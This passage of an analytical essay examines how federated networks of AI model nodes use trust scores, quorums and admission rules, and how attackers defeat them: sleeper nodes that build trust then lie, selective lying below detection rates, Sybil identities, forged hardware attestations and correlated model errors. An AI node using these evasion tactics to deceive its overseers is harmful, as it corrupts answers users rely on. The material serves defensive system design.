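| Situation | Honest score | Compromised score | Compromised share of total weight | Committees in which attackers hold most of the weight |
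|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 1 | 20% | 2.8% |
| Attackers have a poor record | 0.85 | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.33% |
| Attackers have behaved perfectly so far | 0.85 | 1 | 22.7% | 2.8% |
| The same, and all honest nodes are new | 0.50 | 1 | 33.3% | 14.1% |

The scores in the second row are close to those that Jia and colleagues report after about 50 rounds of training. They nearly halve the attackers' share and raise the number of committee seats attackers need from four to five. In the third row, honest nodes make mistakes on 15 percent of checked answers and the attackers make none, perhaps because they pay for a better model. The last row is an extreme case, but a federation moves towards it if it grows quickly or resets its honest members' scores. The attackers have reached the one-third limit without adding a node, and they need only three committee seats.

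Weighting can also concentrate power. Suppose ten of the 100 nodes each have ten times the weight of each of the other 90. An attacker who compromises seven of these ten holds 37 percent of the total weight. With equal votes, the attacker would need 34 nodes to exceed a third. When Kamvar and colleagues always chose the most trusted node that could serve a request, one node, different in each run, eventually handled almost every request it could serve. They therefore chose nodes at random in proportion to trust and reserved a 10 percent chance of choosing a node with no trust yet. Fortytwo caps trust scores.

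Jia and colleagues tested weighting against a Sybil attack by adding 300 false identities to 1,000 honest nodes. Newcomers start with a score of 0.5 and the honest nodes had scores above 0.85, so the false identities held about 15 percent of the voting weight, although they made up 23 percent of the nodes. The system made the right decision about a proposed model 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for a version that made newcomers solve a computing puzzle and 47.6 percent for one that weighted votes by a fixed stake. Both shares are below one-third, so the quorum condition does not explain the whole difference. The test also did not include false identities that built up a good record before attacking.

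### The sleeper node

A sleeper node earns its trust honestly and then spends it. Take the ageing rule of Jia and colleagues and a node that has behaved well for so long that A is almost 20 and B almost zero. It then starts to lie on every query, and the coordinator detects every lie. After k lies,

A = 20 × 0.95ᵏ

B = 20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

score = 0.95ᵏ

The node's score is 0.77 after five lies, 0.60 after ten and 0.51 after 13, and it falls below 0.5 after the fourteenth. The node can still vote then, because Jia and colleagues exclude only nodes with a score of 0.3 or less, and its score reaches that level after 24 lies. If the node answers honestly again after the fourteenth lie, its score returns to 0.90 after 32 honest answers.

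These figures assume that the coordinator detects every lie. If it checks only one query in 100 and leaves the score unchanged for the rest, a node tells about 1,400 lies for every 14 detected. If it counts unchecked answers as good, the score settles near 0.99 and never approaches one half.

The node can do even better by lying selectively. Under this rule, a score settles around the share of good results. A node that lies on one checked answer in ten therefore averages 0.90, which is higher than the score of an honest node that makes mistakes 15 percent of the time. The node from the payroll example, which alters one answer in 10,000, would average 0.9999 even if the coordinator checked every answer.

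Without ageing, a long record of good reports protects a node for much longer. After 1,000 good reports, it takes 1,001 bad ones to bring the original Beta score below one half. In an example from Jøsang and Ismail, a participant receives 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Without ageing, the score returns to its neutral starting value only after the last bad report. With an ageing factor of 0.9, it falls below that value after seven bad reports.

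The tactic is older than AI. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports on valuable transactions, so that nobody can build a reputation on trivial ones. A federation could weight its checks the same way, but the coordinator often cannot tell which queries matter most to a user or an attacker.

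Kamvar and colleagues simulated related attacks on EigenTrust. When attackers made up 40 percent of the network and always served bad files, about 87 percent of downloads were bad without trust scores and about 10 percent with them. Honest users' mistakes accounted for much of that 10 percent. In another simulation, with 53 good nodes and 20 attackers, the attackers did the most damage when they served good files half the time, which made 28 percent of downloads bad.

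Attackers needed to serve fewer good files when they divided the work. Some served only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for accomplices that served only bad ones. Together they could spread 5,000 bad files while serving about 400 good ones, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker served both. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues likewise found that EigenTrust works very well against three kinds of coalition but poorly against one that combines two types of attacker. A federation that lets nodes vouch for each other has the same weakness.

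The theoretical result in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* does not cover sleepers either. It concerns the expected gap between the scores of honest and compromised nodes after T results. If honest nodes succeed at a rate p_h and compromised ones at a lower rate p_b, then

expected gap = (p_h − p_b) × S / (2λᵀ + S), where S = 1 + λ + … + λᵀ⁻¹

With λ = 0.95, the gap reaches 91 percent of its final size after 14 results. The proof assumes that both success rates stay constant. A sleeper has the same success rate as an honest node until it attacks, so the formula predicts no gap. Jia and colleagues call this tactic "reputation farming". They expect ageing to give partial protection, but leave the analysis to future work.

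### Faster penalties and honest mistakes

A smaller λ makes the score react faster to a sleeper, but also to an honest node's mistakes. The following table compares several values of λ. The last column gives the standard deviation of the score for an honest node that gets 85 percent of its checked answers right and whose mistakes are independent.

| λ | Consecutive detected lies before a perfect score falls below 0.5 | Typical fluctuation of an honest node's score |
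|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.21 |

At 0.95, an honest node's score stays close to 0.85. At 0.50, a single mistake drops the score to one half or below, so an honest node's score is that low about 15 percent of the time.

The designer can also make penalties larger than rewards, as one of Fortytwo's update rules allows. Suppose a good result adds 0.01 to the score and a bad one subtracts 0.10. A node's score then tends to fall if it fails more than one check in 11. Because the score depends only on how often a node fails, an honest node with a 15 percent error rate sinks to the minimum, while an attacker who lies on 5 percent of checked answers and gets the rest right rises to the maximum.

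If a node is expelled the first time it fails a check, a sleeper can be caught lying only once. But if the check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest batches, and these errors are independent, about 63 percent of honest nodes will be expelled within 100 checks. Requiring two failures in a row lets an honest node last about 10,000 checks on average. An attacker can exploit this rule by behaving well after each detected lie until it passes another check. The rule also doesn't protect an honest node with a software fault, which may fail every check until its operator fixes the fault.

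Some designs therefore make the penalty reversible. *PoCQ* (2026), another system for federated training, treats a rejected contribution as evidence but not proof of an attack, because an honest participant with unusual data may also be rejected. It freezes all scores during the first rounds, when results vary most. Later it suspends a node whose score falls too low, then readmits it with its original score after a fixed number of rounds. This allows honest nodes to return, but an attacker can also return by waiting out the suspension.

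Fortytwo resets a low score to zero and makes the node repeat its entry tests, which have known answers. This is fairer to honest nodes than putting their return to a vote, although a sleeper can also pass the tests. A coordinator can also suspend a node before its long-term score falls. It can stop sending the node sensitive queries after one serious failure and lower the score only if a repeat test confirms the problem.

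### What weighting adds in practice

Scores are most useful against nodes that are consistently unreliable. Jia and colleagues ran their system on 1,000 cloud machines, 200 of which could train models, and made a fifth of the training nodes send wrong updates 40 percent of the time. When the system considered scores in choosing participants, 91.9 percent of training rounds succeeded, compared with 71.8 percent when it chose at random. Choosing by hardware capability alone gave about 83 percent, so the scores accounted for less than half of the improvement.

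Weighting the updates themselves helped less. With a fifth of the nodes sending reversed updates, the trained model reached 72.6 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for the best rival method without a central server. Jia and colleagues call this advantage modest and do not claim statistical significance. Their evidence comes from having at least three nodes test whether an update improves the model on a public set of 5,000 labelled images. They point out that open-ended text has no such simple test, so the results do not carry over directly to a federation that answers questions.

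Fortytwo was designed for answering questions. Each node writes an answer and then compares random pairs of other nodes' answers, giving a short explanation for each choice. The system combines the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer i a quality π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The method searches for the quality values for the answers that best explain all the comparisons, giving more weight to comparisons from nodes with high trust scores. It then selects the answer with the highest quality.

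Larin and colleagues tested a network of about 35 nodes running three open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Peer ranking chose the correct answer 85.90 percent of the time, compared with 68.69 percent for majority voting among the same models. Trust scores contributed little to this gain. In a separate comparison, removing the weights lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 83.2 percent, which is about three questions. Removing the written explanations lowered it to 79.6 percent. Most of the advantage therefore came from having models compare answers. By the paper's estimate, the full system takes about 40 times as much computation as a single model.

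Larin and colleagues also claim that trust weighting lets the network tolerate more compromised nodes than the classical one-third bound allows. This can be true of the number of nodes. If 40 of 100 nodes are compromised and have trust scores of 0.40, while the other 60 have scores of 0.85, the attackers hold only 24 percent of the weight. That is consistent with the bound, which limits the attackers' share of the weight when votes are weighted. Moreover, the bound applies to keeping a shared record on an unreliable network, which is a different task from picking the best of several answers.

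The reported test is weaker than the claim. Larin and colleagues report usable performance, meaning above 70 percent, with up to 30 percent of nodes compromised, which is less than one-third. That 70 percent threshold is barely above what majority voting achieved with no attackers. The compromised nodes submitted "random or adversarial rankings", but the paper does not describe how the adversarial nodes chose their rankings or whether they coordinated. It reports no test with nodes that first earned high trust scores and then lied. The paper also reports a loss of only 0.12 percentage points when questions contained irrelevant text, such as a remark about a cat on a roof, but this result does not measure robustness to compromised nodes.

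Fortytwo has a separate defence against nodes that promote each other. It records how often node i ranks node j's answers in the top half, and reduces node i's weight if this happens much more often than chance would predict. With 35 nodes and the paper's typical settings, a node that always ranks an accomplice in the top half keeps at most about 2 percent of its weight. However, an honest node that correctly ranks an excellent node in the top half every time receives the same penalty. Larin and colleagues leave open whether the system is provably robust against specific kinds of attack.

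## Admission and the cost of fake identities

The thresholds are based on the assumption that each node has its own operator, but the coordinator can check only a node's identity, which in an open network is usually a free cryptographic key. In a Sybil attack, one party joins under many identities to gain many votes. An operator who adds 50 keys to a federation of 100 honest nodes holds a third of the votes without breaking into any machine. Admission rules try to prevent this by making identities harder to obtain or by checking who is behind them.

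### Why an open network cannot rule out fake identities

*The Sybil Attack (Douceur, 2002)* named the attack and examines how a participant can tell whether two strangers are different parties if it knows them only through their messages. The paper's assumptions favour the defence, because every message arrives within a known time and attackers cannot block anyone else's. Even so, the participant has only three sources of information: a trusted authority, its own tests and the word of members it has already accepted.

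A federation's own admission tests can only check for a scarce resource, such as computation, storage or bandwidth, and the weakest honest member must be able to pass them. An attacker with 64 times that member's resources can therefore pass as up to 64 members. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass as node 101, reuse the machine to pass as node 102, and so on indefinitely. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can give each node data to keep and ask for random pieces of it later. But the data has to fill most of the node's disk for as long as the node remains a member.

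Vouching does not prevent fake identities either. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, q compromised members can admit as many fake identities as they like. Suppose the running example, with 80 honest and 20 compromised nodes, requires 21 vouchers. The compromised nodes supply 20, so each fake identity has to convince only one honest member. If the honest members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with one machine can take all 80 tests in turn, each under a new name, and gain 80 identities.

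Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless all participants have nearly equal resources, all test one another at the same time, and the number of members required to vouch for an identity exceeds the number of faulty members. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network. He also warns that some systems depend on an unacknowledged authority. A network that identifies nodes by internet address, for example, relies on the bodies that allocate addresses, and a change in their rules can undermine its security. Without an authority, an admission rule can still require participants to spend resources on each identity.

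### What an attack costs

Let H be the number of honest nodes and k the number of fake identities. The attacker's share of the votes is s = k / (H + k), so reaching a given share takes

k = H × s / (1 − s)

With 100 honest nodes, an attacker needs 50 fake identities to hold one-third of the votes and 100 to hold one-half. If each identity costs c to enter, the attacker pays 50c or 100c. The table also shows how often the attacker would hold at least four seats on a random committee of seven.

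| Fake identities | Share of votes | Committees with an attacker majority | Total cost | Cost if c = $10 | Cost if c = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 2.9% | 25c | $250 | $25,000 |
| 50 | 33.3% | 16.8% | 50c | $500 | $50,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 100c | $1,000 | $100,000 |

With 50 identities, the attacker can split or block the shared record and falsify about one answer in six. These identities cost 50c, half of what the honest nodes together paid to join. Raising c makes the attack more expensive but also raises the price for every honest newcomer.

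The real cost may be lower, because a federation that pays its nodes also pays the fake ones. A fake identity that answers honestly before it attacks can earn back its entry cost. Larin and colleagues compare the income of k fake identities in Fortytwo with the costs of entry, operation and penalties. In their simulations, running more than one identity is never profitable if entry costs far more than operation and the penalty for identities supporting each other is strong. But their formula includes only the network's rewards. If an outsider pays the attacker to alter answers about a company's payroll system, the attack can be profitable even when the fake identities lose money.

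### Vetted membership

When a network vets its members, an attacker needs a separate verified person or organisation for each identity. Public AI's partners, for example, include national computing centres, and an attacker could not set up 50 of those to win a vote. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the most commonly cited solution and the only one that could eliminate the attack. However, the authority must make sure that each party gets only one identity, which in practice requires manual or in-person checks that are expensive and slow down admission in a large network.

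An attacker can set up front companies. If a convincing one costs $5,000, 50 of them cost $250,000. Stealing the keys of existing members may be cheaper, so the authority also has to discover and revoke stolen identities. A vetted operator can still be dishonest or have poor security. The authority also becomes a target, since whoever controls it controls the member list.

### Deposits and stake

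A deposit makes money the scarce resource. If the federation refunds it when a node leaves, the attacker loses only the use of the money. Fifty deposits of $10,000 total $500,000, but at 5 percent interest, tying up that sum for a month costs about $2,100. The deposit deters lying only if the federation can detect a lie and confiscate the money. Friedman and Resnick point out in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that this requires some authority to decide who has broken the rules.

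A non-refundable fee avoids that decision, but its effect depends on how much money matters to each participant. In Friedman and Resnick's analysis, a fee high enough to deter rich participants from misbehaving and rejoining keeps poor ones out. The best compromise often excludes some honest participants and still fails to deter the richest dishonest ones. In an AI federation, the owner of a single home graphics card would be among the first to stay away.

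Many blockchains give votes in proportion to stake, the money that a participant has locked up. Splitting a stake among 50 identities gains an attacker no extra votes, since the total stays the same. The threshold applies to the attacker's share of all the money staked, so one rich participant can exceed it under a single name. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) notes that one company running many validators, the nodes that vote on a blockchain's record, can have the same effect as a conspiracy without having to recruit other operators.

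*DICE* (2026), a system for the federated customisation of models, limits how far a group's share of the validators can differ from its share of the stake. Each validator must deposit between a minimum amount and one and a half times that amount. Attackers who hold a quarter of the stake can therefore make up at most a third of the validators, which happens when they all deposit the minimum and the honest validators all deposit the maximum.

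An attacker can also bypass admission by bribing existing members. *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) reports a test in which, under one protocol, one compromised validator that bribed three honest ones to leave out a victim's data did better than four compromised validators. The same bribes achieved nothing under another protocol.

### Tests of capability

Larin and colleagues object that deposits favour the wealthy. Fortytwo instead requires new nodes to answer test questions in the subjects they claim to know, such as mathematics or programming. Each correct answer earns credit according to how much computation it takes, and a node needs a minimum total to qualify. The software varies the numbers and wording of the questions so that applicants cannot memorise the answers. Gaining entry for k identities takes k times the work of completing the tests once.

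An entry test keeps out incompetent nodes, but passing it is weak evidence that each identity has a separate operator, because one strong model can take the test once for each identity. If the test has 1,000 questions and each takes 5,000 tokens to answer, each identity needs five million tokens. At BeeNet's price of $0.056 per million tokens, that costs $0.28 per identity, or $14 for 50. Even with a better model at $10 per million tokens, 50 identities cost only $2,500.

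Testing everyone simultaneously would force the attacker to have more computing power at one time, but the attacker could rent it for an hour. Serving software also handles many requests together, so one graphics card can process several tests at once. The coordinator cannot recognise the fake identities by their similar answers, because honest operators often choose the same model. In Fortytwo's experiment, 17 of about 35 nodes ran GPT-OSS 120B.

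Fortytwo also lowers its requirements for specialists in subjects where it has too few nodes. This helps the network fill gaps but shows an attacker which subjects are easiest to enter. After passing a test, the attacker can switch to a cheaper model until the next one, so a federation that relies on these tests has to repeat them without warning.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can sign a statement, called an attestation, that they are genuine and are running a particular program in a protected area. A federation could admit only machines with a valid attestation and allow one identity per processor, so obtaining 50 identities would require access to 50 processors.

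*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on such hardware, explains that an attestation describes the processor and the software but not who has physical control of the machine. Two attacks disclosed in autumn 2025 showed why this matters. In the first, WireTap, researchers with physical access to an Intel server extracted its signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. They then forged attestations to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private data, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

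The second attack, *TEE.fail*, extended the method to newer servers with DDR5 memory, including AMD's, at a similar cost. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys let an attacker run AI workloads unprotected while making them appear to run inside Nvidia's secure environment. A federation might therefore accept an attestation from a node that can read every prompt and alter every answer. If the federation does not limit each processor to one identity, a single stolen key can also support many fake nodes.

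Intel and AMD say that their products do not protect against this kind of physical attack, and a software update cannot fix the weakness. The WireTap paper recommends that networks stop letting just anyone join as a trusted node. One remedy is for the data centre to sign a statement that it has custody of the machine. Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations already show that a machine is in their cloud, and Intel has published a standard that would let any hosting company sign such statements, although the tools were not yet available when the Ritual engineer wrote.

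These signatures bring back the trusted authority that open admission was meant to avoid. They also identify the data centre rather than its customer. An attacker who rents 50 protected machines from a reputable cloud company can obtain 50 genuine attestations, with custody correctly confirmed, and still control all 50 votes.

### Newcomers and cheap pseudonyms

A trust score penalizes a node only if it keeps its name. Under the ageing rule of Jia and colleagues, newcomers start at 0.5. Once a node has fallen below that, after 14 detected lies in a row, its operator does better to rejoin under a new name than to rebuild the old score.

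Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem with a game. In each round, the players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. At the end of every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the past behaviour of every name.

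If players cannot change their names, they can sustain almost full cooperation by cheating only those who cheated in the previous round. This strategy fails if new names are free, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and find partners willing to cooperate. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then one mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

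What works is to make newcomers pay their dues. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a record of their own. This makes starting again unattractive, at a cost to honest newcomers. In a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, the average payoff can approach

1 − α / (2 − α)

where 1 is full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the result is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better as long as new names are free. Some distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable.

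In a federation, the dues can be a probation period with low weight, unpaid test queries or no access to sensitive prompts. If newcomers on probation have a tenth of a vote each, 50 fake identities joining 100 honest nodes hold 4.8 percent of the weight during probation and 33.3 percent afterwards. Probation helps only to the extent that it costs the attacker money to run nodes that behave honestly in the meantime, or gives the coordinator time to discover that the nodes belong together.

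Expulsion has the same limitation. Suppose the coordinator re-runs one query in 100, detects every false answer it re-runs and expels the node at once. A node that lies on every query tells an average of 100 lies by the time it is expelled. If rejoining costs $1,000, including the losses during probation, each lie costs the operator $10. An attacker who earns more than that per lie can keep rejoining.

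Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to prevent re-entry without revealing who anyone is. An intermediary checks each applicant's real identity and certifies one irreplaceable pseudonym per person. It does this with a blind signature, so it never learns the pseudonym, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper without reading it. A federation could then recognise an expelled operator who tries to return without knowing the operator's name. The method protects privacy, but Douceur's conclusion still applies because the method needs an intermediary that can tell applicants apart.

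### Leavers and changes to the member list

A node that is about to leave has no future score to protect, so its operator loses little by lying. The operator can also sell the identity by handing over the node's cryptographic key, and the node and its record would look the same to the coordinator. This is possible in Fortytwo too, although Larin and colleagues argue that nobody can buy a reputation there because it is tied to the key.

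Keys remain dangerous after their owners leave. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* describes attacks in which someone obtains the keys of former validators and signs an alternative history of a blockchain. In a federation, a coordinator that has been offline for months might accept such a history because the signatures match the last member list it received. It needs a recent list from a trusted source before it counts any votes.

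The current members usually decide on changes to that list, which gives compromised members a chance to take it over. If the 100 nodes of the running example require 67 votes to admit a newcomer, any 34 of them can keep honest applicants out. If they require only 20, the 20 compromised nodes can admit accomplices without any honest node's vote.

The federation can reduce the members' power over admission by accepting every applicant who meets published criteria and letting members object only with evidence that others can check. Expulsion should likewise depend on a failed outside check rather than on a vote or a slow reply, since attackers can cause slow replies. Like the voting weights, the member list must stay fixed during a vote. In *DICE*, a validator can first vote two rounds after it registers. Such a delay prevents attackers from adding identities during a vote they are about to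 lose.

Limiting the number of new members gives existing members time to react. If the federation admits at most five nodes a month and no honest ones join, an attacker needs ten months to add 50 identities to 100 honest nodes. But the attacker can also fill all the places and keep honest applicants waiting, so the limit works best with vetting or a random draw among applicants from different organisations.

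### Concentration in live networks

A few parties can still control a network that anyone can join. The best-documented AI example is Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own currency, TAO. It consists of subnets, which are separate markets for tasks such as answering prompts or generating images. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, and the protocol cuts off scores that are too far from the stake-weighted median. Whoever controls more than half of the validators' stake can therefore determine the scores and, through them, the miners' pay.

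*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. Among validators alone, the figure was 66 percent. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets together held 51 percent of the stake. Larger and older subnets tended to be less concentrated.

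Rewards also tracked stake more closely than performance. For miners, the correlation between stake and reward was typically 0.5 to 0.8, while the correlation between performance scores and reward was 0.1 to 0.3. Stake had almost no correlation with miners' performance, so it is a poor indicator of who does good work.

One owner may use several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than the figures show, and one wallet may hold stake for many people. The authors work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, a change they expected to affect concentration. By March 2026 the network had grown to 128 active subnets with up to 256 participants each, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), so the earlier figures may no longer describe it.

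Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile, which in their data increases the number of wallets needed for a majority. But a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting the stake among several wallets. The cap therefore rewards holding extra identities, which brings back the Sybil attack that voting by stake was supposed to prevent.

More recent evidence comes from Solana, a blockchain that does not serve AI models but lets anyone run a validator and weights votes by stake. Owners of its currency can delegate their stake to a validator. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto, Balduf et al., 2026) tracked the network from December 2024 to March 2026. Throughout that time, about 20 validators together held a third of the stake, enough to block decisions. Control over where the stake goes was even more concentrated. Of the roughly half a million accounts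 that delegated stake, 10 to 17 controlled a third of it. Some of these accounts belong to exchanges and other intermediaries that manage money for many owners, so the figure measures control rather than wealth.

Geographic concentration creates a further risk. Validators in Germany held 10 percent of the stake at the start and 30 percent at the end, and on some dates they held more than a third. Many had moved to data centres in Frankfurt, where fast connections improve their earnings. A quorum spread over hundreds of validators could still fail because of one country's laws or a fault in one city.

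Over the same period, the number of active validators fell by 44.5 percent, from 1,397 to 775. Small validators are the most likely to lose money, because a validator's income grows with its stake while its costs hardly change. Of the validators that left, 78 percent were unprofitable at the time. The currency also lost about 60 percent of its value against the dollar, which Sokoto and colleagues think partly explains the departures. This drop made any given share of the stake cheaper to buy.

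High participation costs can weaken a federation that gives each node one vote. If there are 100 honest nodes and each identity costs c, an attacker needs 50 identities to hold a third of the votes, for a total of 50c. If the federation doubles the entry cost and half of the honest nodes leave, the attacker needs only 25 identities at 2c each, and the total is still 50c.

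## Why nodes that follow the rules can be wrong together

Admission rules try to ensure that every node has a separate operator. But nodes with separate operators can still fail together if they rely on the same model, software or supplier. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

Nodes can be wrong together in two ways. Honest nodes may share a mistake, for example because their models all learned the same outdated drug dose. Or an attacker may take over many nodes at once through something they share, such as a flaw in their serving software. An honest node that is mistaken still follows the protocol and votes only once, whereas a node under an attacker's control may also vote twice, lie selectively or stay silent.

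### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers studied shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the results and accepts the majority result. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of this assumption. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference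 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of the same tests, though independent failures would have coincided less than once on average.

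Some parts of the problem led different programmers to make the same error. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can give a wrong result when a computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by measuring the angle between them, and forgot that this angle can be either zero or 180 degrees.

Based on the published counts, an average single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while at least two programs in a random committee of three would have failed on about 37. Voting would therefore still have cut failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the committee would have failed on about one test in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

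Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other problems and did not show that N-version programming is useless. Some of the method's supporters criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method has recently attracted new interest because language models make it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

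### The Honest Quorum Problem

He and Yu use the term Honest Quorum Problem for cases where a quorum of honest nodes approves something false. "Honest" here means only that the nodes obey the protocol. In their example, several AI nodes review a request to give a software account write access to a live system. Every node receives the same evidence, signs one vote and answers on time. A quorum approves the request, even though granting it would break a rule that keeps two parts of the system separate.

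Votes alone cannot rule out a shared mistake, because nodes can cast the same votes for a safe request and a dangerous one. The proof covers any voting rule that ever accepts a request. Without a limit on shared mistakes, the dangerous case could occur every time. The coordinator therefore needs either an outside check or a limit on how many honest nodes will endorse the same false answer.

Adding copies of the same model does not provide such a limit. Let C be an event that makes every copy approve the same false answer, such as an error in the model's training data that affects a particular question. If the copies have enough votes to form a quorum, then

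P(the coordinator accepts a false answer) ≥ P(C)

Suppose each node errs independently on 5 percent of queries, and all wrong nodes give the same answer. A majority of seven nodes is then wrong on about 0.02 percent of queries, and a majority of 21 on about one in a billion. If all the nodes also share a mistake on 1 percent of queries, the majority's error rate cannot fall below 1 percent, however many nodes the coordinator adds.

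### Quorums that allow for shared mistakes

He and Yu extend the usual quorum conditions with two numbers. The first, e, is the largest number of honest nodes that endorse the same false answer. The second, u, is the largest number of honest votes the coordinator cannot count toward a correct answer, because the nodes wrongly reject it, abstain, reply too late or express it in a form that does not match the others. Both exclude the f compromised nodes.

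A false answer can collect at most f votes from compromised nodes and e votes from mistaken honest ones. The quorum must be larger than their sum:

q > f + e

To prevent two conflicting decisions, any two quorums must still have more than f nodes in common:

2q − N > f

Mistaken honest nodes do not affect this condition because they vote only once.

Finally, a correct answer must be able to reach the quorum even if all compromised nodes stay silent and u honest votes are unusable:

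q ≤ N − f − u

With 13 nodes, f = 2 and u = 1, the second condition requires at least eight votes, and the third allows at most ten. The following table adds the first condition.

| Honest nodes that may share a false answer (e) | Votes needed to outnumber false ones | Quorums that meet all three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8, 9 or 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 8, 9 or 10 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 or 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 |
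| 8 | 11 | None |

With e = 8, the two compromised nodes and eight mistaken ones can give a false answer 10 votes. The coordinator would need 11 votes to be safe, but a correct answer may get only 10.

Combining the conditions, and ignoring rounding, gives the minimum size of the group:

N > 2f + e + u and N > 3f + 2u

If e and u are both zero, this reduces to the classical requirement of more than 3f nodes.

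A coordinator that only compares answers to a question with one right answer doesn't need the second condition, because the first already prevents any false answer from reaching a quorum. A committee of seven with f = 1 and u = 1 can then tolerate three shared mistakes if it requires five votes.

Unlike f, the designer can estimate e and u. This involves giving the nodes tasks with known answers and recording how many honest nodes endorse the same false answer and how many correct votes are missing. The results are statistical, so each limit holds only with a certain probability. If the limit e is exceeded at most 1 percent of the time and the limit u at most 2 percent, both hold at least 97 percent of the time.

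Testing cannot easily rule out rare shared mistakes. If the number of shared false votes never exceeds e on any of 500 test tasks, the designer can be 95 percent confident only that it exceeds e on less than 0.6 percent of such tasks. Establishing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million tasks. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

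Measuring how often pairs of nodes err together is not enough either. Suppose three nodes are always right on 90 percent of questions. The other 10 percent are hard, and there are two possible patterns of error, in which nodes that are wrong together give the same answer:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three nodes wrong | 2.5% of questions | Never |
| Exactly two nodes wrong | Never | 7.5% |
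| Exactly one node wrong | 7.5% | Never |
| Error rate of each node | 5% | 5% |
| Any given pair wrong together | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Each node and each pair of nodes has the same error rate under both patterns. But a coordinator that requires all three votes accepts a false answer on 2.5 percent of questions under pattern 1 and never under pattern 2. If it requires only two votes, it accepts a false answer on 2.5 percent of questions under pattern 1 and 7.5 percent under pattern 2. The designer therefore has to test all three nodes together.

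### How often language models share mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33 percent of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

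More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One possible reason is that good models fail mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. A coordinator will therefore get fewer wrong answers from better models, but those wrong answers are more likely to win a vote.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

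κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree on about 81 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 88 percent, κ is about 0.36. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. By this measure, too, mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

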